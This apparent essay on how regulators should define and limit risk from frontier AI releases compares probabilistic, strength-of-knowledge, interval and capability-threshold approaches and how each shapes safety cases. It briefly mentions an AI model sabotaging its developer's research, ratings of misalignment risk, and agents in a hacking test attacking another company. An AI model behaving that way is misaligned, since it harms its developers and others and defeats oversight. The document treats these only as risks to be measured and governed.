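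Their paper also shows how easily assessors can misapply the scheme. An appendix reproducing Flage and Aven's criteria labels the row for high uncertainty "Strong" knowledge. This is apparently a mistake for "Weak", since the original links those conditions to significant uncertainty and the paper's main text rates knowledge correctly. A sample report card also rates the résumé screening "very high risk" because of moderate harm and high uncertainty. The paper's own ranking criteria reserve that rating for potentially extreme consequences, and give moderate consequences with weak knowledge as an example of moderate risk.

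### What a distribution over frequencies leaves out

Kaplan and Garrick would say that their distribution over frequencies already accounts for the quality of the evidence, because limited evidence makes it wider. When data are insufficient, they write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". They also quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who observed that any probability depends on all the background propositions a person takes into account.

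Aven agrees that an assessor can always state a probability and that it depends on background knowledge, but disputes that the distribution shows how good that knowledge is. Aven (2010) imagines an analyst in the 1970s who puts a 1 per cent chance on an offshore diver developing health problems within 30 years. There were no strong signs of danger at the time, but many divers later became seriously ill. Hindsight makes this example look more persuasive than it is, because unlikely things do happen. Still, a note alongside the estimate that nobody understood the long-term effects of diving would have given a regulator a reason to commission medical studies.

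Aven's main example is a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, Norway. In a simplified model, the chance of a leak is 0.005. After a leak, the gas has a 30 per cent chance of igniting at once, in which case no member of the public dies. Otherwise there is a 20 per cent chance that it ignites later and kills five or ten people. The chance of at least one death is therefore 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.0007.

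Aven then follows Kaplan and Garrick and puts a range around each input, which gives a distribution for the chance of at least one death, from about 0.0002 to 0.0016. This distribution does not capture all the uncertainty, because every value in it assumes that gas igniting immediately harms no member of the public.

Assumptions of this kind mattered at the real plant. The analysts assumed that if a passing ship struck a gas tanker at the quay, the escaping gas would ignite immediately. They therefore didn't study how far the cloud might drift towards the public. Aven cites another risk researcher, Vinnem, who found no explanation of how such cold, heavy gas could ignite in that way. Vinnem also reports that engineers later reassessed the plant with its full design and estimated that accidents killing at least 100 people would be 56 times as frequent as in the first study.

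The family of curves for the AI release has the same weakness. Both of its pandemic frequencies might be based on the assumption that nobody steals the model's weights and removes its safeguards.

A follower of Kaplan and Garrick can reply that the analysts should put a probability on the theft. Suppose the theft has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would raise the yearly frequency of a pandemic to 1 in 100. The average yearly frequency then becomes 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0006, and the expected harm rises from $100 million to $595 million a year. This reply works well for any assumption that somebody has noticed, and it gives a regulator more information than the word "weak" does.

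Aven accepts that analysts can do this for particular assumptions, but argues that they can't do it for all of them. Every calculation rests on assumptions, some of which will be hard even to state. The rating is a warning about the assumptions that remain, much as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row allows for scenarios that nobody has listed, but neither method can identify what is missing.

Assessors can also use the rating when they cannot define a distribution over frequencies. Aven declines to define a frequency for a terrorist attack, because nobody can describe a population of similar situations in which to count attacks. The same problem arises for a particular AI model sabotaging its developer's research. An assessor can still state a degree of belief that the sabotage will happen and rate how strong the evidence for that belief is.

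### Keynes's weight and Ellsberg's urns

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a probability from the amount of evidence it rests on. New evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds to the amount of evidence, which Keynes called the "weight" of the argument. He remained unsure how important weight was.

Keynes's weight, the amount of relevant evidence, differs slightly from Flage and Aven's strength of knowledge. If a trial contradicts a model that every expert trusted, the weight increases because there is more evidence. But the strength of knowledge could fall from strong to weak, because the model predicts badly and the experts may now disagree.

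In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the issue with a choice between two urns. The first contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second also contains 100 red and black balls, but the player doesn't know how many there are of each. The player bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins $100 if the guess is correct. Many people prefer the first urn whether they have to bet on red or on black.

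No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences. Someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on red should think that red has less than a 50 per cent chance in the unknown urn. By the same reasoning, black also has less than a 50 per cent chance, but the two chances have to add up to 100 per cent.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that these people are making a mistake. A player can toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails. The chance of winning from the unknown urn is then exactly 50 per cent, whatever the mix of balls. This is a strong argument about urns, but it depends on the player being able to bet on either colour. An AI regulator can't use it, because society can't choose to gain from a pandemic.

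The answer is clearer when the player can learn something before betting. Suppose someone draws a ball from the chosen urn, shows it to the player and puts it back. The chance of winning stays at 50 per cent for the known urn, but if every mix was equally likely at the start for the unknown urn, a red ball raises the chance of drawing red again to 67 per cent. To a player who cares only about the average prize, seeing one draw is therefore worth $17 for the unknown urn and nothing for the known urn.

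The difference in knowledge should therefore affect a choice when there is time to learn, just as research into the pandemic's frequency was worth paying for only while the analysts were unsure of it. But Kaplan and Garrick's distribution already represents this difference, because it is wide for the unknown urn and narrow for the known one.

Suppose the unknown urn also contains 40 green balls, which nobody mentioned. The player's distribution covers only mixes of red and black, so it is wrong however carefully the player drew it up. If the other 60 balls are half red and half black, red and black each have a 30 per cent chance of being drawn. A note that nobody had inspected the urn would have been a useful warning, of the kind Aven wants to add.

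The urn example doesn't show whether the strength of the evidence should affect a final choice, when there is no chance to learn more. A person who uses only probabilities will treat two dangers alike if they have the same probability and damage, however weak the evidence for one of them. Other decision rules give extra weight to ambiguity, economists' term for unknown probabilities like those of the second urn.

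### Are the ratings good enough to use?

Goerlandt and Reniers support the idea of rating evidence but doubt that this scheme does it reliably. They describe a case in which the assumptions are very reasonable and the experts agree, but there are no data and the models predict poorly. One assessor could call the knowledge weak because two of the conditions for weak knowledge hold, while another could call it moderate because the case lies between the two extremes.

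Flage and Aven responded by having assessors rate each criterion as strong, moderate or weak, and take the lowest of the four as the overall rating. This removes the ambiguity about how to combine the criteria. But assessors can still disagree about what counts as "much reliable data". Goerlandt and Reniers expect this disagreement because people interpret words for probability very differently.

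Ratings of the strength of knowledge are subjective, but so are the probabilities, so this objection is weaker than it seems. A rating that comes with its reasons is also easier to dispute than a number alone, because a critic can challenge the assumptions directly. In a University of Stavanger podcast, Aven suggests saying, for example, that a scenario is unlikely, with a probability below 1 per cent, and that the evidence for this is relatively weak because it depends on certain questionable assumptions.

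Ratings are also hard to combine. Rating four criteria on a three-level scale gives 81 possible combinations. The lowest-rating rule classes one of these as strong, 15 as moderate and 65 as weak. Some analysts move a risk up one category, for example from medium to high, whenever the knowledge behind it isn't strong. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that this would happen in 80 of the 81 cases, so few risks would stay low. The 81 cases aren't equally common, but for a new AI model the ratings would often be weak.

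Moving a medium risk up a category because its evidence is weak can also give it the same label as a high risk with strong evidence, although a regulator might want to study the first and prevent the second. It also treats weak evidence as a sign of greater risk, when a poorly supported estimate may be too high. The participants in the persuasion tournament who thought 3 per cent was far too high an estimate of the chance of extinction from AI would also call the evidence weak.

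The best response is to report the probability and the strength of knowledge separately, as Aven's 2016 review describes. Each scenario also needs its own strength-of-knowledge rating. If the AI release received a single rating equal to its lowest, the pandemic scenario would make that rating weak, and readers would not learn that the fraud estimate was reliable.

The most serious objection is that companies could game the ratings. Goerlandt and Reniers compare two analysts who both have strong data, expert opinion and assumptions. One uses no model and gets an overall rating of strong, since assessors may skip a criterion that isn't relevant. The other adds a crude model that predicts poorly, and the rating drops to weak. An AI company could therefore improve its rating by leaving out an analysis that might have found a problem. It could also call its knowledge weak to dismiss an alarming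 estimate.

*Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* (Aven, 2019) adds a fifth criterion, how thoroughly people have examined the knowledge itself. This includes whether anyone has assessed what happens if the assumptions fail, whether anyone has checked the events that the analysts ignored as too improbable, and whether people from outside the original group have looked for weaknesses.

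These questions would make gaming harder, especially if a regulator chose the outsiders and counted a missing analysis as weak until the company showed it was irrelevant. They wouldn't stop a company from hiding data. But an inspector can check a company's claim to have plentiful, reliable data, which isn't true of a published low probability.

Aven would call food safe only if the probability of harm is low and the knowledge behind that judgment is strong. Commercial flying meets this standard, with about 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights and extensive relevant data. No new AI model could meet it for engineered pandemics, however low the estimated probability, because the knowledge behind the estimate would be too weak. If a regulator applied the standard to every danger, almost every advanced model would fail, so the regulator couldn't use it to choose between them. Aven also warns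 in the podcast that too much attention to possible surprises would make people so averse to risk that "nothing good would happen".

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Another way to show weak knowledge is to replace a single probability with an interval, called an imprecise probability. Aven explains that an assessor who gives an event a probability of 0.95 is as sure of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn where 95 of the 100 balls are red. If the assessor gives a probability of at least 0.95, the comparison is with an urn where 95 or more of the balls are red, but the assessor doesn't say how many.

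Intervals avoid adding information that the assessor doesn't have. Suppose a company knows only that its filter misses some share of dangerous requests between 0 and 1, and that the most likely share is one-half. Aven points out that this knowledge doesn't determine a single distribution. If the distribution has one peak, at one-half, the chance that the filter misses more than three-quarters of dangerous requests could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. An analyst who picked one such distribution could report 12.5 per cent, but that figure would come from the choice of distribution and not from anything known about the filter.

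Unlike ratings, intervals work in calculations. Suppose the assessors of the AI release give these ranges:

| Scenario | Probability per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.45 to 0.55 | $90 million to $110 million |
| Grid attack | 0.005 to 0.02 | $50 million to $200 million |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.000001 to 0.001 | $1 million to $1 billion |

The total is between $141 million and $1.31 billion a year, so it could be less or more than the release's $400 million in benefits. If the pandemic estimate is at the bottom of its range, the total is at most $311 million and the benefits exceed it. If the pandemic estimate is at the top, the total exceeds the benefits whatever the other two figures are. Unlike the earlier total of $300 million, the intervals show how much the result depends on the pandemic estimate.

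An interval can also show how much the answer depends on the starting belief. An assessor who accepted both of the earlier starting beliefs about unlisted disasters would report a single figure for the reactors and an interval from about 0.01 to 0.33 a year for frontier AI. But an assessor who accepted every possible starting belief would learn nothing from any amount of evidence, because some starting belief would always be strong enough to outweigh it.

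The assessors of the AI release would also have to choose the ends of the interval, and they would need a reason to stop at 1 in 1,000 for the pandemic instead of 1 in 100. Aven notes that the knowledge behind an interval is normally stronger than the knowledge behind a single figure, because an interval is a less specific claim, but an interval also gives less information about what the experts think. An interval can depend on a false assumption too. If the assessors set the range for the pandemic on the assumption that nobody steals the model's weights, a theft could push the true figure far above 1 in 1,000, so the interval needs a note about that assumption as much as a single probability does.

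## From a description of risk to a decision

The assessors of the AI release can now give a regulator scenarios, a risk curve, a range of $141 million to $1.31 billion for the expected harm, and a rating of the evidence behind each figure. The regulator still needs a decision rule to determine whether the company may release the model. A sceptic could argue that the decision depends on this rule and that the definition of risk is only a matter of words. Two people who agree on every scenario, every probability and the value of every outcome will make the same choice, whatever they call "risk".

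### No risk is acceptable in isolation

Kaplan and Garrick would partly agree. They suspect that people have argued for so long about how much risk is acceptable because that is the wrong question. They write, "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" A rational person takes a risk only for its benefits, and only if the same benefits aren't available with less risk and no cheap precaution would reduce it. The person should therefore compare the costs, benefits and risks of every option. The acceptable risk is the one that comes with the best option, and all others are unacceptable, "even if smaller".

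The AI release has an expected harm of $300 million a year and benefits of $400 million. Suppose the company could instead release a weaker model with an expected harm of $50 million and benefits of $100 million. Someone who judges by averages would choose the stronger model despite its larger risk, because its net benefit is $100 million a year rather than $50 million. But if a $40 million filter would halve the chance of a pandemic and so prevent $50 million of expected harm, the same person would reject releasing the stronger model without the filter, because the filter would prevent more harm than it costs.

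This argument works best when the same person bears the risk and gets the benefits. With an AI release, the company and its customers get most of the benefits, while a pandemic started with the model's help would kill people who never used it. Those people have a reason to want a limit on the risk itself, however profitable the release is.

A definition of risk may also lose its connection to choice. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues observe in *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* that many later writers treat risk as a concept independent of choice. Some researchers like this because it lets them describe risk without probabilities. But Borgonovo and colleagues say that a risk analysis then loses its normative support, meaning the reasons why a rational person should act on it.

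They restore the connection by matching each version of Kaplan and Garrick's definition to a theory of expected utility. Scenarios with known frequencies fit John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, and scenarios with degrees of belief fit Leonard Savage's. The family of risk curves fits a 2013 theory that separates chance from lack of knowledge. These theories start from axioms about consistent preferences. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Anyone who accepts the axioms has a reason to rank options by expected utility.

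Aven's approach is the most vulnerable to this criticism, because no comparable axioms determine how rating the evidence "weak" should change a choice. But expected utility theory gives the weakness of evidence no extra weight in a final choice, so anyone who wants to give it weight, like the people who prefer Ellsberg's known urn, needs another rule.

### What each rule requires

To rank options by expected utility, a regulator needs the probability and value of every outcome of every option, including the benefits. Scenario triplets provide this information only for the harmful outcomes. Expected harm is enough to evaluate those outcomes only if badness rises in exact proportion to damage.

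Under maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, a person who can't settle on one set of probabilities works with a range of them. They find the worst expected result for each option anywhere in the range, then choose the option whose worst result is best. Suppose the regulator can forbid the release, allow it, or allow it with a $200 million safeguard that rules out a pandemic. With the assessors' ranges, the yearly net benefits are:

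| Option | On the best estimates | At the worst end of the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| No release | $0 | $0 |
| Release | $100 million | −$910 million |
| Release with the safeguard | $0 | −$110 million |

A regulator who uses the best estimates allows the release, and one who uses maxmin forbids it. Maxmin would forbid it even if the assessors cut the top of the pandemic range from 1 in 1,000 to their best estimate of 1 in 10,000, because losses from fraud and grid attacks, at the top of their ranges, would already cancel $310 million of the benefits. Maxmin is therefore very cautious when several estimates are uncertain at once. Assigning zero to "no release" also assumes that withholding the model does no harm, which would be false if the model could have helped stop a natural epidemic.

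Climate planners use a related method called robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success. Ziosi and colleagues consider such methods largely untested for frontier AI. They are also wary of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that nobody can quantify.

A precautionary rule doesn't require a probability. In the version that Taleb and colleagues defend, nobody may take an action that could cause ruin until they have shown with near-certainty that it is safe. A regulator who applies it needs a list of severe, irreversible scenarios and a judgement of how well anyone understands them. Expected harm doesn't help the regulator because it contains neither. For the AI release, the rule would block the model because of the pandemic scenario, for which the evidence is weak, and leave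 fraud to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The rule has the same problem as Aven's standard for calling something safe, which is that almost any advanced model would fail it.

Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, risks must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so the operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The $200 million safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so it fails a plain cost-benefit test. But if the regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the company must still buy the safeguard. The product definition suits this part of ALARP well, because the regulator mainly has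 to compare a measure's cost with the reduction in expected harm.

A frequency-consequence limit line sets a maximum probability for each level of damage. American aviation has a single point on such a line: failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. NASA similarly judges missions against a maximum probability of losing the crew. For AI, suppose a regulator decides that the yearly probability of damage of at least x must not exceed $150 million divided by x. The two versions of the company's model then compare as follows:

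| Damage of at least | Limit | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.75 | 0.5101 | 0.1022 |
| $10 billion | 0.015 | 0.0101 | 0.0022 |
| $1 trillion | 0.00015 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The original version passes and the new one fails, although the new one has lower expected harm ($240 million against $300 million). A regulator needs a risk curve to apply this rule. If the assessors supply a family of curves, the regulator must also specify which one has to stay below the line. The original version passes on its average curve, but the assessors see a 10 per cent chance that the true frequency of a pandemic is 91 in 100,000, about six times the limit.

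Limit lines don't account for benefits, which is Kaplan and Garrick's objection to any fixed standard of acceptable risk. Also, ten models that each stay just under the line can together go far over it, so the regulator needs a limit for the industry as a whole too.

| Rule | What the regulator must know | Which description supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Probability and value of every outcome | Scenario triplets, plus benefits |
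| Maxmin expected utility | A range of probabilities for each outcome | Triplets with intervals, plus benefits |
| Precaution | Severe and irreversible scenarios, and how well people understand them | Scenarios and damage, with strength of knowledge |
| ALARP | Harm with and without each safeguard, its cost, and an upper limit | Expected harm, plus the probability of death |
| Limit line | Probability of exceeding each level of damage | Risk curve |

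The sceptic is right about someone who already has all this information. But an official definition affects what companies collect and report, and therefore which decision rules a regulator can use later. A regulator who receives only the $300 million figure can compare it with the benefits but can't apply a limit line, maxmin or precaution. With the triplets, the regulator could calculate that figure and also draw the risk curve that a limit line requires. Maxmin would require intervals as well, and precaution would require a judgement of the strength of knowledge.

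### Thresholds based on capability

AI companies mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which require particular safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's planned safeguards for these models include filters on dangerous requests, access controls and protection against theft of the weights.

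The main argument for these thresholds is that companies can test for abilities now. Nobody has to estimate how many terrorists will try to make a virus, a number on which experts may differ tenfold. Companies can also put the safeguards in place before anyone is hurt, so they don't need a record of past disasters.

Testing is becoming less decisive, though. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like", which the threshold was supposed to avoid.

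The main argument against capability thresholds is that ability is only a source of risk, while decision-makers need a result in units of harm and likelihood, as Touzet and colleagues point out. In the earlier example, the model certainly could help engineer a pandemic. The yearly chance of an attempt was 0.02 and the chance that it succeeds was 0.01, so the yearly probability of a successful attempt was 0.0002. If attempts become five times as likely, that probability rises to 0.001, but every test of the model's ability gives the same result.

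Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify when they aren't tied to a particular path to harm. They also find capability thresholds poorly suited to violations of fundamental rights, which tests of a model's capabilities may not reveal.

A regulator could keep the thresholds and derive them from a limit on risk. If the limit for an engineered pandemic were 1 in 10,000 a year, the model in the example would need safeguards that stop at least half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The company could then test its safeguards against that target. The figures of 0.02 and 0.01 would still be rough guesses, but critics could challenge them. The company would also have to revisit its safeguards if attempts became more common.

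Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Capability thresholds for AI don't provide such guarantees, because they only trigger safeguards, which may fail. Touzet and colleagues think today's AI models are too opaque for strong guarantees, and they want more research into systems that can be proven safe.

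### Marginal risk

Some companies also consider marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in a baseline situation. A precedent is the principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

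Decision theory gives some support to judging a model by its marginal risk, because a choice should depend on the differences between the options. Suppose nine companies already offer models that could help engineer a pandemic, and the yearly probability of such a pandemic is 0.0001. If a tenth company has a similar model, withholding it would protect almost nobody, because would-be attackers can use the other nine. But a regulator who can restrict all ten models could remove most of that probability. Each company may therefore be right that its own model makes little difference, even though the industry's total risk is unacceptable.

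A moving baseline makes this worse. If every new model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the best existing one, the permitted risk after twenty releases is 6.7 times what it was at the start. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that risk could build up undetected across the industry in this way.

Anthropic's policy has moved towards marginal risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The version in force since July 2026 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest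 protections would set the pace.

The policy includes some checks on this reasoning. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report covering the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the report. These checks make the argument visible but don't limit the absolute risk.

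### What the companies' frameworks limit

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent meant the framework didn't mention the matter, and 100 per cent meant it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They graded only the written commitments, so a company with good safety practices but a vague framework would score badly.

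Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33 and Google DeepMind got 20. The median was 18. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Meta led on setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, with 22 per cent, ahead of OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. No company expressed its tolerance as a product of severity and probability, and the best score on that criterion was 10 per cent.

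SaferAI graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, but the current one has the same gap: its thresholds and its rules for risk reports include no maximum probability of harm. The three leading developers compare as follows, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind as Stelling and colleagues found them:

| Company | What triggers safeguards | How severe a harm | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | The most severe harms, such as existential threats | None |
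| OpenAI | Two levels of capability, High and Critical | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | "Severe harm", which it doesn't define | None |

OpenAI's framework also had a marginal-risk clause, which let the company consider competitors' practices when judging whether its own safeguards were adequate. Google DeepMind declined to set any standard of acceptable risk for misaligned AI, saying that its thresholds in that area were exploratory.

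The low scores are good evidence that companies haven't committed themselves to numerical limits, but weaker evidence about how safe the companies are. SaferAI based the criteria on its own earlier proposal for managing AI risk, and it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The criterion on severity and probability also assumes the product definition. Under a literal reading, a company that published a limit line would get no credit, although a limit line contains more information than a maximum expected harm.

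Companies do judge probabilities, but often express them in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and one kind of unknown misalignment as "very unlikely". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The change is informative, but readers can't tell from it whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

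The words also don't show how strong the evidence is. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous report, from February, which rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. It concluded that the report didn't adequately support this rating and identified significant problems with the analysis. This means that the knowledge behind the rating was weaker than the report implied, not that the risk was higher than Anthropic thought. Aven wants risk descriptions to show this distinction.

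Companies can also act when no threshold has been reached. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's policy allows it to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. That flexibility is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't help outsiders predict what the company will do.

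### European and American standards

European rules go further towards requiring an estimate of risk. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models by signing the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025. Signatories must model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity. They may express the result in words or numbers, as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. A company could therefore report a risk as "moderate", or pair a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. Only the second would let a regulator check the risk against a limit line, even roughly.

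The Code also requires signatories to decide in advance what risk they will accept, usually by defining tiers of capability, and to leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. It accounts for strength of knowledge indirectly, since weaker evidence calls for a wider margin. But the Code doesn't fix the margin's size, and companies may struggle to measure it. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a buffer for a sixfold scale-up of its models. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, and that it had relied partly on rough predictions.

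The margin may have to be wide because AI is progressing quickly. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, it roughly triples in six months. A company that tests its models twice a year would need a margin wide enough to cover that increase, even if its tests were perfect.

In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and set dates in January 2027 for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It is not yet clear whether the standards will define risk. Without a definition, an auditor could still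 check that a company ran its tests and that its board read the results. But to check a claim that the remaining risk is low, the auditor would need to know what the company means by "risk" and how much of it counts as low.

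## What a safety case must show under each definition

To check a company's claim that the remaining risk from its model is low, an auditor needs to see the reasoning behind the claim. In many industries, companies set out this reasoning in a safety case. The definition of risk affects what the safety case has to show, which evidence is relevant and what new information would overturn it.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

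The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and industries from carmaking to healthcare now use them. Touzet and colleagues describe the usual structure, in which the writer makes a claim about safety, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with an argument and evidence. The writer also looks for defeaters, conditions under which the argument would fail.

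Suppose a company claims that its filter stops at least 90 per cent of requests for help with making a virus. Its evidence is a log of test requests, nearly all of which the filter blocked. Its argument is that the test requests resemble those of real attackers, so the filter should work about as well after release. A possible defeater is that real attackers will rephrase a request hundreds of times, while the testers tried each one once. The company could respond by running harder tests, improving the filter or making a weaker claim.

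Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case template that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without an argument, a reader can't tell why the test results should apply to real attacks.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim branches into smaller claims until each branch ends in evidence. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

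*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) requires safety case writers to have considered hazards and defeaters so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment. No developer could meet this standard for a model whose abilities people are still discovering after its release. A more realistic aim is to state in advance what information would reopen the case.

### How AI proposals word the main claim

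Two papers from 2024 brought safety cases into the debate about frontier AI. Joshua Clymer and colleagues wrote *Safety Cases*, which Feakins and colleagues quote, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) wrote *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Their main claims differ from each other and from two versions published in 2026:

| Proposal | Main claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | The system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting | How unlikely |
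| Buhl and colleagues | The system is safe enough in a given operational context | How safe is enough |
| Feakins and colleagues | The system does not lead to catastrophic impact | Whether any probability above zero is acceptable |
| Anthropic's policy, on weapons | Users and thieves do not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm | More likely than what, and by how much |

Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. By that definition, the safety case for the AI release with three dangers would not have to cover a $200 million wave of fraud. The company would only have to argue that a grid attack or a pandemic is unlikely. Their combined chance is about 1 per cent a year, and readers could disagree about whether that counts as unlikely.

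Anthropic's wording is about a change in probability. Suppose the release adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic. If that chance was 1 in 1,000, the release makes a pandemic 1.1 times as likely. If it was 1 in 100,000, the release makes a pandemic 11 times as likely. The model adds the same number of expected deaths in both cases, but only the second increase would clearly count as "significantly more likely".

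In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" because it can't yet specify which tests and safeguards will be needed. It concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a risk assessment good. A regulator could settle part of that disagreement by defining risk and setting a limit on it.

### A limit on expected loss

Suppose a regulator asks for a safety case for the AI release with three dangers. The regulator and the limits in this example are fictional.

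The regulator starts with the product definition and asks the company to show that the expected loss is below $400 million a year, the value of the release's benefits. The company estimates the loss at $300 million and argues that harms other than fraud, grid attacks and pandemics are too small to matter, so the case passes.

The company's evidence on fraud is banks' records of past losses. For grid attacks, it has a few past cases and engineers' models of blackouts. For the pandemic, it has only experts' estimates, including a 0.5 chance that the model can help.

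A reviewer should concentrate on the pandemic estimate, because it is the least certain and the case has only $100 million to spare. If a laboratory trial proved that the model can help, the pandemic's expected harm would double to $200 million. The total would then be exactly $400 million, and the claim would fail.

Fraud is more likely to force a revision within a few years, because it is common enough to measure. If each wave of fraud turned out to cost $500 million instead of $200 million, the expected loss would rise to $450 million. The company could make the case pass again by halving the probability of fraud, which would lower the expected loss to $325 million but leave a pandemic as likely as before.

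### A limit on trillion-dollar losses

The regulator now uses scenario triplets and limits the yearly probability of losing $1 trillion or more to 1 in 100,000. The company's estimate for the pandemic is 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit, so the safety case fails, and reducing fraud wouldn't change that.

To meet the limit, the company needs a safeguard that stops at least nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. It can test this. If 29 independent attempts all fail, and they are a fair sample of what real attackers would do, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten would get through. Waiting isn't a practical alternative, because it would take about 300,000 years without a pandemic to bring the upper bound on the frequency down to 1 in 100,000.

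If a safeguard stopped exactly nine in ten attempts, the pandemic risk alone would still equal the limit. A reviewer could then object that grid attacks vary in size. If one in 1,000 of them cost $1 trillion, they would add another 1 in 100,000 to the annual probability, bringing the total to twice the limit.

The company must also argue that its list is complete, or at least that unlisted scenarios add very little to the probability. It could ask outsiders to write scenarios, work backwards from possible disasters as well as forwards from the model's abilities, and count how many past incidents its earlier lists had missed. None of this would prove the list is complete, and a reviewer could defeat the claim with one plausible scenario that the company hadn't considered.

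An incident can require a developer to revise its safety case even if it does little damage. The break-in at Hugging Face had limited immediate consequences, so it would hardly have changed an estimate of expected loss. But if a developer had not listed the possibility that agents in a hacking test would attack another company, it would have had to explain why its search missed this and what else it might have missed.

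### A small probability supported by strong knowledge

Suppose the company improves its filter and lowers its pandemic estimate to 1 in a million a year. The expected loss falls to $201 million, and the pandemic estimate is now a tenth of the regulator's limit of 1 in 100,000 for losses of $1 trillion or more. The regulator then applies Aven's test, which requires both a sufficiently small probability and sufficiently strong knowledge. Aven doesn't define "sufficiently", so for losses that large the regulator keeps its existing limit and also requires strong knowledge on all four of Flage and Aven's criteria.

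The pandemic claim fails because the knowledge behind it is still weak on all four criteria. The new figure also depends on the assumption that the filter works as well against real attackers as it did in tests.

To pass, the company would need laboratory trials, models whose predictions had proved accurate, and agreement among experts from different schools of thought. Another item on Aven's checklist is whether anyone has looked for "unknown knowns", facts that some people know but the analysts don't.

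Assumptions about filters can fail in ordinary ways. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filter coverage from May 2025 to April 2026. A safety case that assumed the filters covered every chat would have been wrong for those eleven months, even if no contractor asked for anything dangerous.

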